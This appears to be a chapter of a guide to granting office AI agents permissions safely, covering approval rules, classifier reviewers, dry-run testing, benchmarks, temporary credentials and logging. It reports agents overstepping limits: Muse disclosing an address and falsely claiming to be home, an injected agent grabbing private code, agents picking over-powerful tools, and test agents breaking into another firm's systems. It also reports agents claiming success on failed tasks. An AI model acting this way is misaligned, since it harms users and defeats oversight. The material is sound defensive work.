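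In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's address, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb found out only after the buyer had come to his building.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots Robb posted. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account.

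Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he says he thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. After examining the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing that address.

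David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer, and Mint reports the same promise as coming from Meta itself. Meta also acknowledged a separate error, in which Muse seemed to offer another of Robb's items for $100 less than the minimum he had set.

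Robb's account and Meta's reply can both be true. Muse had permission to send messages, which let it accept an offer, disclose an address or claim that somebody was at home. Robb expected to make those decisions separately, but a single setting covered them all. The screenshots do not show why the agent acted as it did.

In November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) said that users must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. Robb was selling, so the rule on purchases would not have helped him.

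If the distributor's clerk chose "always allow" for supplier replies, the agent could agree to a higher price or tell a driver to deliver when the warehouse is closed. The firm should require approval for any message that makes a commitment, whatever tool the agent uses to send it. A program cannot reliably recognise a commitment in free text, so the simplest rule is to require approval for every message except fixed templates that contain no commitments.

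### Better uses of a reviewer's time

A reviewer can only catch mistakes that she can see. If an approval request shows only "Send reply to supplier?", she can't notice a wrong date in the reply. For an email, she needs the full text, the attachments and every recipient, including people copied in. For a payment, she needs the amount and account number beside the invoice, with a warning if the account has changed since the last payment.

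The runtime should take the approval preview from the tool call itself, because a summary by the model could leave out a mistake. If the agent changes the text or the amount after the person approves it, the approval should lapse.

Choosing which actions need approval by their dollar amount directs attention to those that could cost the most. In the earlier example of a day with 49 invoices of $1,000 and one of $51,000, checking only the largest covers 51% of the money. The other 49 invoices still add up to $49,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the total.

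Approval by recipient can do the same for messages, but it may also let more errors through. Suppose 60 of the distributor's 80 daily messages are routine replies to known suppliers. If the clerk skipped those, she could spend two minutes on each of the other 20 and still finish in 40 minutes. But if errors were spread evenly across all 80, 0.6 wrong messages a day would go out unread, nearly four times the 0.16 that get past her when she reads everything. The method makes sense only if the routine messages are much safer, for example because a program fills in the payment dates.

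Reviewing in batches reduces interruptions and makes it easier to compare similar items. If the clerk sees 20 payment replies together, she may notice that they all promise the same date. She could read the day's drafts in four sets of 20 rather than all 80 at once, although Anthropic's study did not test whether breaks restore attention. Batching would make suppliers wait longer for answers. The clerk needs to be able to reject one draft without rejecting the batch, and the screen should not have an "approve all" button.

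### A second model as the reviewer

A firm can also have another model check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews the riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions planted in a document do not reach it directly.

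When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If there is nobody to ask, the run ends.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers. Human review would have added little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

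The classifier did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic employees wanted, missing 17% of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of a separate set of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. At the distributor, if the finance manager wrote "please sort out this invoice", a classifier might treat that as permission to pay it.

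Results from real use also favour the automated check. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. The harm was also graded by a model.

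Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without a reviewer, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

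These results all come from coding agents. If the 17% and 0.4% error rates also applied to the distributor's email, a classifier would stop about one message a day, and the clerk could read that one instead of all 80, saving most of her 40 minutes. About 0.14 wrong messages a day would still go out, slightly fewer than if she read every message and caught 80% of the wrong ones. The firm would have to test the classifier on its own email before relying on it.

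There is good reason to doubt that Anthropic's classifier would do so well, because an email with the wrong payment date looks harmless, unlike many dangerous commands. The classifier does not receive the results of the agent's searches, so it could not compare the date with the accounting system. Anthropic acknowledges that it also can't determine whether the agent found a job's identifier or invented it. The same would apply to a bank account number. An ordinary program that compares dates and account numbers with the firm's records would catch these errors more reliably.

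Simon Willison objects to relying on AI for protection against prompt injection because the same input can produce different decisions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which quotes him, recommends combining automated reviewers with fixed restrictions. For example, a classifier could check the tone and content of the distributor's emails, while the sending program blocks any address not on the list.

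### The argument over compulsory approval

Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action. In its study of agent autonomy, quoted by Resilient Cyber, it argues that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It suggests asking instead whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers interrupt its agents less, but the experiment with paid testers supports its view that frequent approvals can be a weak check.

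Intervening after an agent has acted works best when somebody can still undo the damage. Claude Code can edit files within a project without consulting the classifier, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. But once a supplier has read a confidential price list, the distributor cannot undo the disclosure. For actions like this, approval is the last chance to prevent the harm, so even an imperfect reviewer may be worthwhile.

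Companies that make agents already single out some actions for human review. Meta requires approval for each purchase, and OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Requiring approval for everything irreversible would still be too broad for an office. The distributor's agent sends 80 messages and makes 50 payments a day. At 30 seconds each, 130 approvals would take 65 minutes, and most would be routine. The firm should also consider how much an error would cost and whether a program could catch it. The distributor could use these rules:

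- **Reading, labelling and saving drafts:** the agent does not need approval.
- **Template replies to known suppliers:** the agent sends them without approval if a program fills in the facts. The clerk reads 20 of them each day to look for a repeated fault.
- **Free-text replies, first contacts and attachments:** the clerk approves each message after seeing exactly what will go out.
- **Payments:** the finance manager approves every payment at first, because her checks save far more than they cost. She can later exempt small payments to existing suppliers, within a daily limit.
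- **New bank details:** a person makes the change.

The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If the finance manager is on holiday, the agent should hold the payment or send the request to a named deputy. It should never make the payment just because the request has timed out.

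## Testing an agent before it gets the next permission

The distributor needs to know how often its agent would be wrong before letting it take an action without approval. Months of good drafts are weak evidence if the clerk has been correcting them and nobody has counted the corrections. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own.

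### From a dry run to live use

In a dry run, the runtime records the agent's proposed actions and people check them, but nothing carries them out. The distributor can build a test around one:

1. Define the new action and list the errors that would be unacceptable.
2. Make a dry run on real work.
3. Have people grade every proposal.
4. Let the agent act alone in a small share of cases.
5. Widen that share or stop, following a rule that the firm wrote before the test began.

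Suppose the firm wants the agent to send its overdue-invoice reminders, which make up 20 of its 80 daily messages. Unacceptable errors might include writing to the wrong customer, stating the wrong amount, threatening legal action, or chasing an invoice the customer has already paid or disputed. A clumsy sentence would be a minor error. The firm should list the unacceptable errors before testing, because people who have just seen an error may be tempted to call it harmless.

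During the dry run, the agent works from the real list of overdue invoices and produces a complete tool call for each reminder. The runtime stores the call without running it, and the clerk sends the day's reminders herself. This tests the agent's wording and its decisions about whom to write to and when to leave a customer alone.

Before she looks at each proposal, the clerk should decide what she would do, because a plausible message could sway her. She then checks its details against the accounting system. The finance manager can grade some of the same proposals separately. If the clerk and manager often disagree, the list of errors is too vague.

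If a person will still approve some cases, the firm should test the agent and the approval rule together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records, using a system that accepted some answers and sent others to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But reaching 76% with human help required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

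Their method picks the cheapest review rule on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on a separate set. The distributor should do the same with a rule such as "the clerk approves reminders above $10,000", because a threshold fitted to last month's errors will look better on that month's mail than on next month's.

Engineers often call the small live release a canary. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone explicitly authorized to stop it. The paper also notes that restoring an agent's old settings does not reverse its effects on the outside world, so the first share should be small. At 10%, the distributor's agent would send two reminders a day. A fault that spoiled every reminder for two days would reach four customers instead of 40.

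A program should choose the 10% at random, because a trial on customers the clerk considers easy would be a poor guide to the others. Live use also exposes problems that a dry run can't, such as addresses that no longer work.

### How much a clean record proves

If the agent's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

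> 95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

The 95% describes the test. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

| Cases checked | Bound with no errors | Bound with one error | Working days to collect messages | Working days to collect invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 8% | Under 1 | Just over 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | Under 4 | 6 |
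| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 38 | 60 |

The firm can collect 300 messages in under four working days, but a test of reminders has to count only reminders, and collecting 300 of those takes 15 working days.

For payments, a bound of 1% is too loose because it would allow the 125 wrong payments a year calculated earlier, worth $250,000. A bound of 0.1% would allow 12 or 13, worth about $25,000, but testing to that bound requires 3,000 invoices, which the firm needs 60 working days to collect. The firm could save time by running the agent on old invoices, provided it restores the records to their state on the day each invoice arrived. Otherwise, the agent could see in the accounting system which invoices turned out to be duplicates.

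Suppose the dry run of reminders finds one error in 300 cases: the agent proposed chasing a customer who had paid the evening before. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the firm had planned a test of 475 cases from the start, it could have allowed one error and still supported a rate below 1%. The cause is easy to fix, because the sending program can check for a payment just before each reminder goes out. But the firm then has to restart the count, since the first 300 cases came from a different system.

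The firm also has to limit the number of attempts. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test that allows no errors. Allowing up to five attempts would raise that chance to 22%. Such a test can also reject a good agent, since one with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When the bound is too optimistic

Test cases are often easier than real ones. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks in a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models several paraphrases of the same tasks and found that many were sensitive to the wording. The distributor should therefore test with customers' actual emails, including angry ones and long forwarded threads, and cover the end of a month, when many invoices fall due.

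A large sample can contain very few of the cases that matter most. In the earlier example with one $51,000 invoice a day among 49 small ones, 300 invoices would include only six large ones. Six cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 39%. The firm could collect large invoices for a separate test, or leave them with the finance manager.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Repeated faults violate that assumption, so the number of days matters more for them than the number of messages. The 300 messages from four clean days would seem to show an error rate below 1%, but four clean days are compatible with a fault that occurs on about half of all days. Sixty clean days would lower that limit to about 5% of days.

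Finally, the bound covers only errors the reviewer can catch. If the clerk notices 80% of them, 300 apparently clean cases put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.25%, not 1%. If she notices only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the bound is about 7%.

A falling number of corrections is a doubtful reason to give an agent more permissions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent earn more autonomy one skill at a time, one condition being that people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier. The paper acknowledges that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Planting errors in the work can reveal whether this has happened.

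### Changes that restart the count

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. The distributor should start counting again after any of these changes:

- a different model or model version, including one that the supplier introduces automatically
- new standing instructions, or a change to what the agent stores in memory
- an updated connector or an additional tool
- a new source of data or a new type of customer
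- a change to the approval rule that the firm tested with the agent

A new phone number in a fixed template should not require another 300 cases, as long as somebody reads the new text.

The administrator needs a way to spot changes other people make. For agents built in ChatGPT, OpenAI provides a version history and records every configuration change. Builders can preview a new version before publishing it, or republish an earlier one. Going back to a version that passed its test is a sensible response to a bad update, but the old result still applies only if the model and connectors haven't changed.

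The firm can make retesting easier by saving a few hundred graded cases, along with the records the agent saw at the time. It can run a new version on these cases overnight and reject it if it does worse. A good result is less informative than a bad one because staff may have adjusted the instructions to suit those cases, so the new version still needs a dry run on current mail.

### Evidence from simulated offices

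Published tests can help a firm decide which errors to look for, but they don't measure how often its own agent makes them. The most relevant tests check for unwanted actions as well as completed tasks, but these are still uncommon. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven collections of professional tasks and finds a safety component in only one, AutomationBench.

Agents do best in a fairly orderly office environment. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks involving 500 emails, 300 calendar events, and customer and project records. A program checked whether each task left the records in the correct state. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9%. On an earlier version of the test in 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% and caused harm in 26%.

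Some of the remaining mistakes would matter for an agent that sends payment reminders. One task was to book a meeting with a colleague if he had overdue work. Nothing was overdue, but two items were due that day, and the model booked the meeting anyway. An agent with the same weakness might send a customer an overdue notice on the due date. In another case, a search returned its maximum of five results, and the model treated them as the complete set. The distributor's agent could miss a sixth email in which the customer disputes the invoice.

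At the distributor's 80 messages a day, a 1.9% rate would mean about 1.5 harmful messages daily, but this is not a reliable estimate. Styles and Miller say their results are optimistic because real inboxes contain thousands of old messages and spam. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. The 690 tasks come from 69 templates, so there are fewer than 690 independent cases.

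AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is designed to be harder. Its simulated companies use email, spreadsheets and business records, and its tasks include finance. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to record a sale and notify the right teams. The agent has to deal with three customers with similar names, outdated exchange rates and a routing rule in somebody's email. The grading program checks that the right teams received the notice and that three other teams did not. The distributor's graders should also check whether any reminders went to customers who should not have received them.

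When *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) introduced the test in April, no model completed even 10% of the tasks. By early December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard were 65% in finance and 46% in customer support. This progress is a good reason to retest an agent that failed a few months ago. The low scores in April were also due in large part to the designers' traps, since even a small Claude Haiku model scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

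Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs 657 of Zapier's private tasks and scores unwanted actions separately. Its checks include guardrails, which are business rules the agent must not break. The company's *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported in July that every model it had tested broke some of these rules, with averages from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task.

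Results from late November on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* show why a test should measure both completed work and violations. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of its objectives, but its score fell to 79.3% once violations counted against it. A firm that measured only completed work would have missed most of the model's shortfall from a perfect score. Counting only violations would be just as misleading. The much weaker Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.00 violations, probably because it did so little.

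The agents' own reports were no substitute for these checks. Shepard and Salimans found that three leading models declared success in 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed. This is a reason to be cautious about rules that reduce human review when an agent says it is confident. In an example policy from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), people review everything during a trial, after which a routine item may go out without review if its stated confidence is at least 0.85. The distributor should adopt such a threshold only if its own dry run shows that the agent's confident proposals contain far fewer errors than its other proposals.

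AutomationBench runs each task once, so it does not measure whether an agent would succeed again. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 customer-service and internal-support tasks 20 times each. A program rejected any attempt that made a wrong or extra change to the records or missed a required one. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, but it completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

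Opus 5 never failed on nearly half the tasks, but it succeeded in only about 36% of attempts on the others. If its failures had been spread evenly, with a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have completed almost no task 20 times in a row. The distributor should therefore sort its dry-run results by type of case. If most errors involve part-paid invoices, the clerk can keep handling those, and the firm can test the agent on a fresh batch of the other cases.

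Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures, on average, to trouble with tools. Agents failed to recover from errors or unsuccessful searches, and sometimes carried on as if a failed action had worked. Rabanser and colleagues found most models robust to artificial faults such as timeouts, but a timeout is easier to recognise than a search that finds the wrong customer. A dry run may hide poor error handling if the runtime reports every proposed action as successful, so the firm should make some actions return errors.

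Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times, and all the models were inconsistent. In their simulated airline support tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. There were only 26 of these tasks, another model graded the violations, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. But the finding supports testing an agent for longer before it handles payments than before it sends reminders.

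### A completed decision record

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The distributor can add its test results to that statement so a later administrator can see what the firm tested and which cases it left out.

The record below uses 400 ordinary reminders instead of 300 to allow for errors the clerk missed. She caught 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90%, and adjusting for that rate raises the bound from 0.75% to about 0.83%. Even if her true catch rate were 76%, roughly the lowest consistent with this result, the bound would stay just under 1%. The dry run included only 20 reminders for balances above $10,000, too few to justify sending those without approval.

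| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 20 April, the agent may send ordinary payment reminders without approval |
| Owner | Finance manager |
| Purpose | Save the clerk about 20 minutes a day |
| Existing access | Read the accounts mailbox and save drafts |
| New access | `Mail.Send`, which only the sending program holds; it accepts only the reminder template and the customer's billing address on file |
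| Version | Model, instructions and connector as of 22 February, with no changes since |
| Unacceptable errors | Wrong customer or amount; paid or disputed invoice; threat of legal action |
| Rule set before testing | No unacceptable errors in 400 ordinary reminders or in the live trial |
| First dry run | Failed: in 300 reminders, one chased an invoice that the customer had paid the evening before |
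| Correction | The sending program now checks for payment just before sending |
| Second dry run | Passed: 400 ordinary reminders in 21 working days, with no unacceptable errors |
| Upper bound | About 0.83%, after allowing for errors the clerk missed |
| Live trial | Passed: 10% of ordinary reminders for 10 working days, then 50% for another 10; of 114 reminders, two bounced and went to the clerk |
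| Still needs approval | Balances above $10,000, overseas customers and any reply to a customer |
| Limits | 25 reminders a day and one per invoice per week, so a two-day fault could affect at most 50 messages |
| Stop rule | After one unacceptable error, the agent returns to drafting the same day; the clerk can order this without asking anyone |
| Next test | After any change that restarts the count, and by 20 July at the latest |

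## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing access

The distributor's agent now sends payment reminders without approval. It uses that permission for a few minutes a day, but the credential works at any hour until somebody withdraws it. Temporary access reduces the time that a permission is available but unused. The agent keeps a small set of permanent permissions, and a separate program grants any others for a single task.

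### Access that ends with the task

Suppose the firm also lets the agent pay existing suppliers, up to the $20,000 daily limit. The payment run could work like this:

1. The agent's permanent credential lets it read the accounts mailbox and save drafts, but not pay anyone.
2. At 2 p.m., a scheduler starts the payment run and asks an issuing program for permission to submit payments.
3. The issuer checks that the task is on its list. It gives the payment program a token that covers existing suppliers only and expires at 2:30 p.m.
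4. The agent proposes payments, and the payment program uses the token to submit those that pass its checks.
5. At 2:30 p.m. the token stops working, even if the run has not finished.

Some services already issue tokens of this kind. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub, which stores software code, can give an application a token that expires after an hour and covers only named projects and permissions.

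The temporary payment credential is usable for two and a half hours a week, about 1.5% of the time that a permanent one would be. This protects the firm if somebody steals the token or a planted instruction reaches the agent in the evening. But if the payment run itself is faulty, the agent could still send $20,000 to the wrong accounts within the half hour, so the two-day exposure stays at $40,000.

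Access can outlast a token's expiry time. Many connections use a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which the connector exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Access then continues until somebody revokes the refresh token, even if the administrator sees a token that lasts only an hour. For temporary access, the issuer should not give out a refresh token.

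### Working out what each task needs

The issuer has to know which permissions each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could predict this from a written request. Noyan used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it required from a set of 15. Noyan trained a small language model as a classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

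In this design, the agent receives a permission only if the department's role allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limits based on the department alone removed 27.9% of the points on average. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

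That comparison starts from an agent with all 15 permissions for every task, which is more than a careful firm would grant. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the permissions that remained after department limits were applied. The greater problem is that the measure also counts removing permissions the task needed as an improvement. With the full system, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

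Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

The rules on combinations added nothing when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after using the first. The study did not test this suggestion or use a live agent.

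A classifier also reads the description of the task, so an attacker who can influence that text may obtain extra permissions. The distributor's agent does the same few jobs every day, so the administrator can avoid this risk by writing a fixed list of permissions for each job. The scheduler can then choose the list based on the event that started the run, so a supplier's email cannot add permissions to it.

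### Elastic least privilege

Fixed lists suit an agent less well if its needs change partway through a task. A coding agent might read a program, find a fault and only then need permission to edit. For such cases, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which includes the penalty for approaching a forbidden combination described earlier. The proposal has these parts:

- **Baseline:** the permissions the agent always holds, at no cost.
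- **Envelope:** the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
- **Ceiling:** actions and combinations that the issuer always refuses, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two.
- **Lease:** the time limit on each extra permission. In their example, it is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- **Cost:** a charge for every minute the agent holds extra permissions.
- **Budget:** the balance that pays this charge. It refills slowly, and if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions.

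The charge depends on what the agent holds and how often it has asked:

> cost per minute = combination multiplier × sum of (power × repeat factor)

A permission's power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The combination multiplier is the penalty described earlier, and the repeat factor starts at 1 and rises with each recent request.

In the worked example, a programmer's agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. Its baseline lets it read the public lists of reported problems for two projects. Its envelope covers reading and editing the code of 50 projects, 48 of them private. One task is to repair a public project that no longer builds.

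1. The agent asks to read the code. It has already read text from strangers, so the multiplier is 1.5 and the cost is 1.5 units a minute.
2. Six minutes later, it has found the fault and asks for permission to edit. Editing a public project adds a second property, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and editing would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, and the repeat factor brings this to about 14.
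3. After another six minutes, the agent has finished and gives up both permissions. The task has cost 93 units.

If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and been able to edit for more than three times as long.

Later, the agent reads a public report containing a planted instruction to collect the programmer's private code and publish it. It begins asking to read one private project a minute. By the eighth, the cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget cannot cover a ninth. The issuer combines the remaining requests into one question for the owner, who sees that an agent assigned to summarise a list wants to open 22 more private projects. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

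The agent also tried twice to publish, but the ceiling blocked both attempts and so prevented the theft. The budget only shortened the exposure, and each private project was still open to the agent for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to copy it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and advise putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each one.

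This proposal has not been tested in deployment. The example is a short simulation, with figures chosen to make the mechanism visible. The proposal's guarantees hold only if every route the agent can use passes through the issuer, so one overlooked password in a connector would defeat them. An attacker could also use up the budget to block the agent's legitimate work.

A strict version of the ceiling would never let the distributor's agent send a reply, because the agent reads suppliers' messages and payment records in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve each exception, or that a trusted program pass cleaned information to a separate session. The distributor's sending program does something similar for reminders, since it accepts only a template and an address on file.

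### Agents that choose more power than they need

The elastic proposal shows the agent the cost of each permission, in the hope that it will choose the lower-cost one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that agents often choose badly at present, with 6 of 11 picking an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

The figure comes from a simulation in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. One task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The narrow tools do this through the normal personnel system, while a broad one writes directly to the database and skips that system's checks.

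The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a violation if, within five turns, the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones. The violation rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The 30% figure describes agents that were deliberately obstructed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one failed attempt in 13 others, and after two failed attempts in another 35.

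*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same scenarios, confirms that the errors lead models to use broad tools far more often. Two Qwen models used a broad tool at some point in 70.4% and 87.7% of scenarios with the errors, compared with 8.1% and 6.1% without them.

The follow-up also shows that the original measure can make an agent look more careful than it is. The measure did not count a violation when an agent tried each narrow tool once and then used a broad one, even though a narrow tool always worked on the second try. Kimi K2.5 committed violations in 18.0% of scenarios but used a broad tool at some point in 87.3%. The rates also vary between studies, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 55.9% in the original test and 12.9% in the follow-up.

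The researchers then added a note to each tool's description, giving its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B's violation rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model mostly tried all the narrow tools before turning to a broad one, and the share of scenarios it completed without any broad tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. That share reached 51.1% when the researchers also told the model to prefer minimal permissions and retry failed tools. They didn't enforce a budget or ceiling, so the experiment tested only one part of the elastic proposal.

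At the distributor, one tool might correct a supplier's phone number and another might edit the whole supplier record, including the bank account. If the narrow tool timed out, the agent might use the broad one. The administrator should switch off the broad tool, because even with the label and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a broad tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

### Shared agents that run unattended

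The wrong person can still use narrow and temporary permissions if anyone can start the agent. Suppose the finance manager builds an agent to answer questions about payments, connects it through her own account and adds it to a Slack channel with 20 colleagues. A warehouse supervisor in the channel could then use it to read her payroll messages or, if the connection permits sending, write to suppliers in her name.

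This is the confused deputy problem again, but it is harder to notice when the agent runs unattended. Nobody signs in when a schedule or a new message starts the agent, so it uses whatever connection its builder saved. Guests from other companies may be able to start it. If another program copies incoming email into the channel, a stranger could start the agent by sending an email.

The records may also identify the wrong person. The mail service's log would show that the finance manager's account opened the payroll messages, but would not mention the supervisor. If the agent asked for approval in the channel, the supervisor might approve an action that relies on the finance manager's authority. Approval requests should therefore go to the owner of the connection.

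When the builder leaves the firm, closing her email account may stop the agent without warning on the day of a payment run. But if she also gave the agent a login to a supplier's portal, it could go on using that login for months with nobody responsible for it.

For an agent in a shared channel, a service account is safer than the builder's own account, provided it can open only what everyone in the channel may see. For anything more sensitive, each person should connect their own account and start the agent privately. The administrator can test this by having the colleague with the fewest rights ask the agent for a harmless test message that only the builder can open. If the agent produces it, people in the channel can use the builder's access.

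### What the log must record

After an error, someone who was not present must be able to work out what the agent did and why. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence for this. The table applies them to a $2,000 payment that the distributor's agent sent to the wrong account.

| Evidence | What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The instructions, invoice and emails that the model had in front of it | Whether a false email caused the error |
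| Tools and capabilities | The tools and scopes available at the time | Whether the agent could have changed the bank details itself |
| Actions and decisions | Every call with its arguments, result and time, including refusals | Whether the agent paid again after an error |
| Authority | The person or event that started the run, the account it used and anyone who approved | Whose permission the payment relied on |
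| Output and later effects | The payment reference, and any message or record based on it | Who else received wrong information |
| Configuration | The versions of the model, instructions and connector, and the limits in force | Whether the fault began with an update |

Each run should have its own number, which the runtime attaches to every call. The finance manager can then match the agent's log with the mail server's records and the bank statement.

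These outside records matter because the agent does not write them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises firms to keep logs out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence.

A complete log also duplicates much of the mailbox, including bank details and disputes. The distributor should limit who can open the log, and the agent should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them.

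Somebody also has to read the log when nothing seems wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into another company's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic already had records of similar incidents involving its own agents, but reviewed them only after OpenAI's announcement. At the distributor, the clerk could read the full log of one randomly chosen run each week.

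### Signals that should stop the agent

Some signals should stop the agent automatically, before anyone has worked out the cause. The distributor could use these:

- The agent reaches a limit on messages, payments or changed records.
- It makes the same call three times with the same arguments, or more than 100 calls in one task.
- It tries to use a tool or open a record that has nothing to do with the task.
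- A service refuses three calls in a row, since the agent may now be looking for a way around the refusal.
- Somebody uses its credential from an unfamiliar computer, or when no task is running.
- It proposes a payment to an account that changed in the past week.
- A customer or supplier reports a wrong message or payment.
- The log stops receiving entries while the agent is working.

As SC Media points out, narrow rules like these miss new kinds of failure. Broad rules, however, produce so many false alarms that staff stop reading the alerts. Vaguer signs, such as unusual wording, should therefore alert the clerk without stopping the agent.

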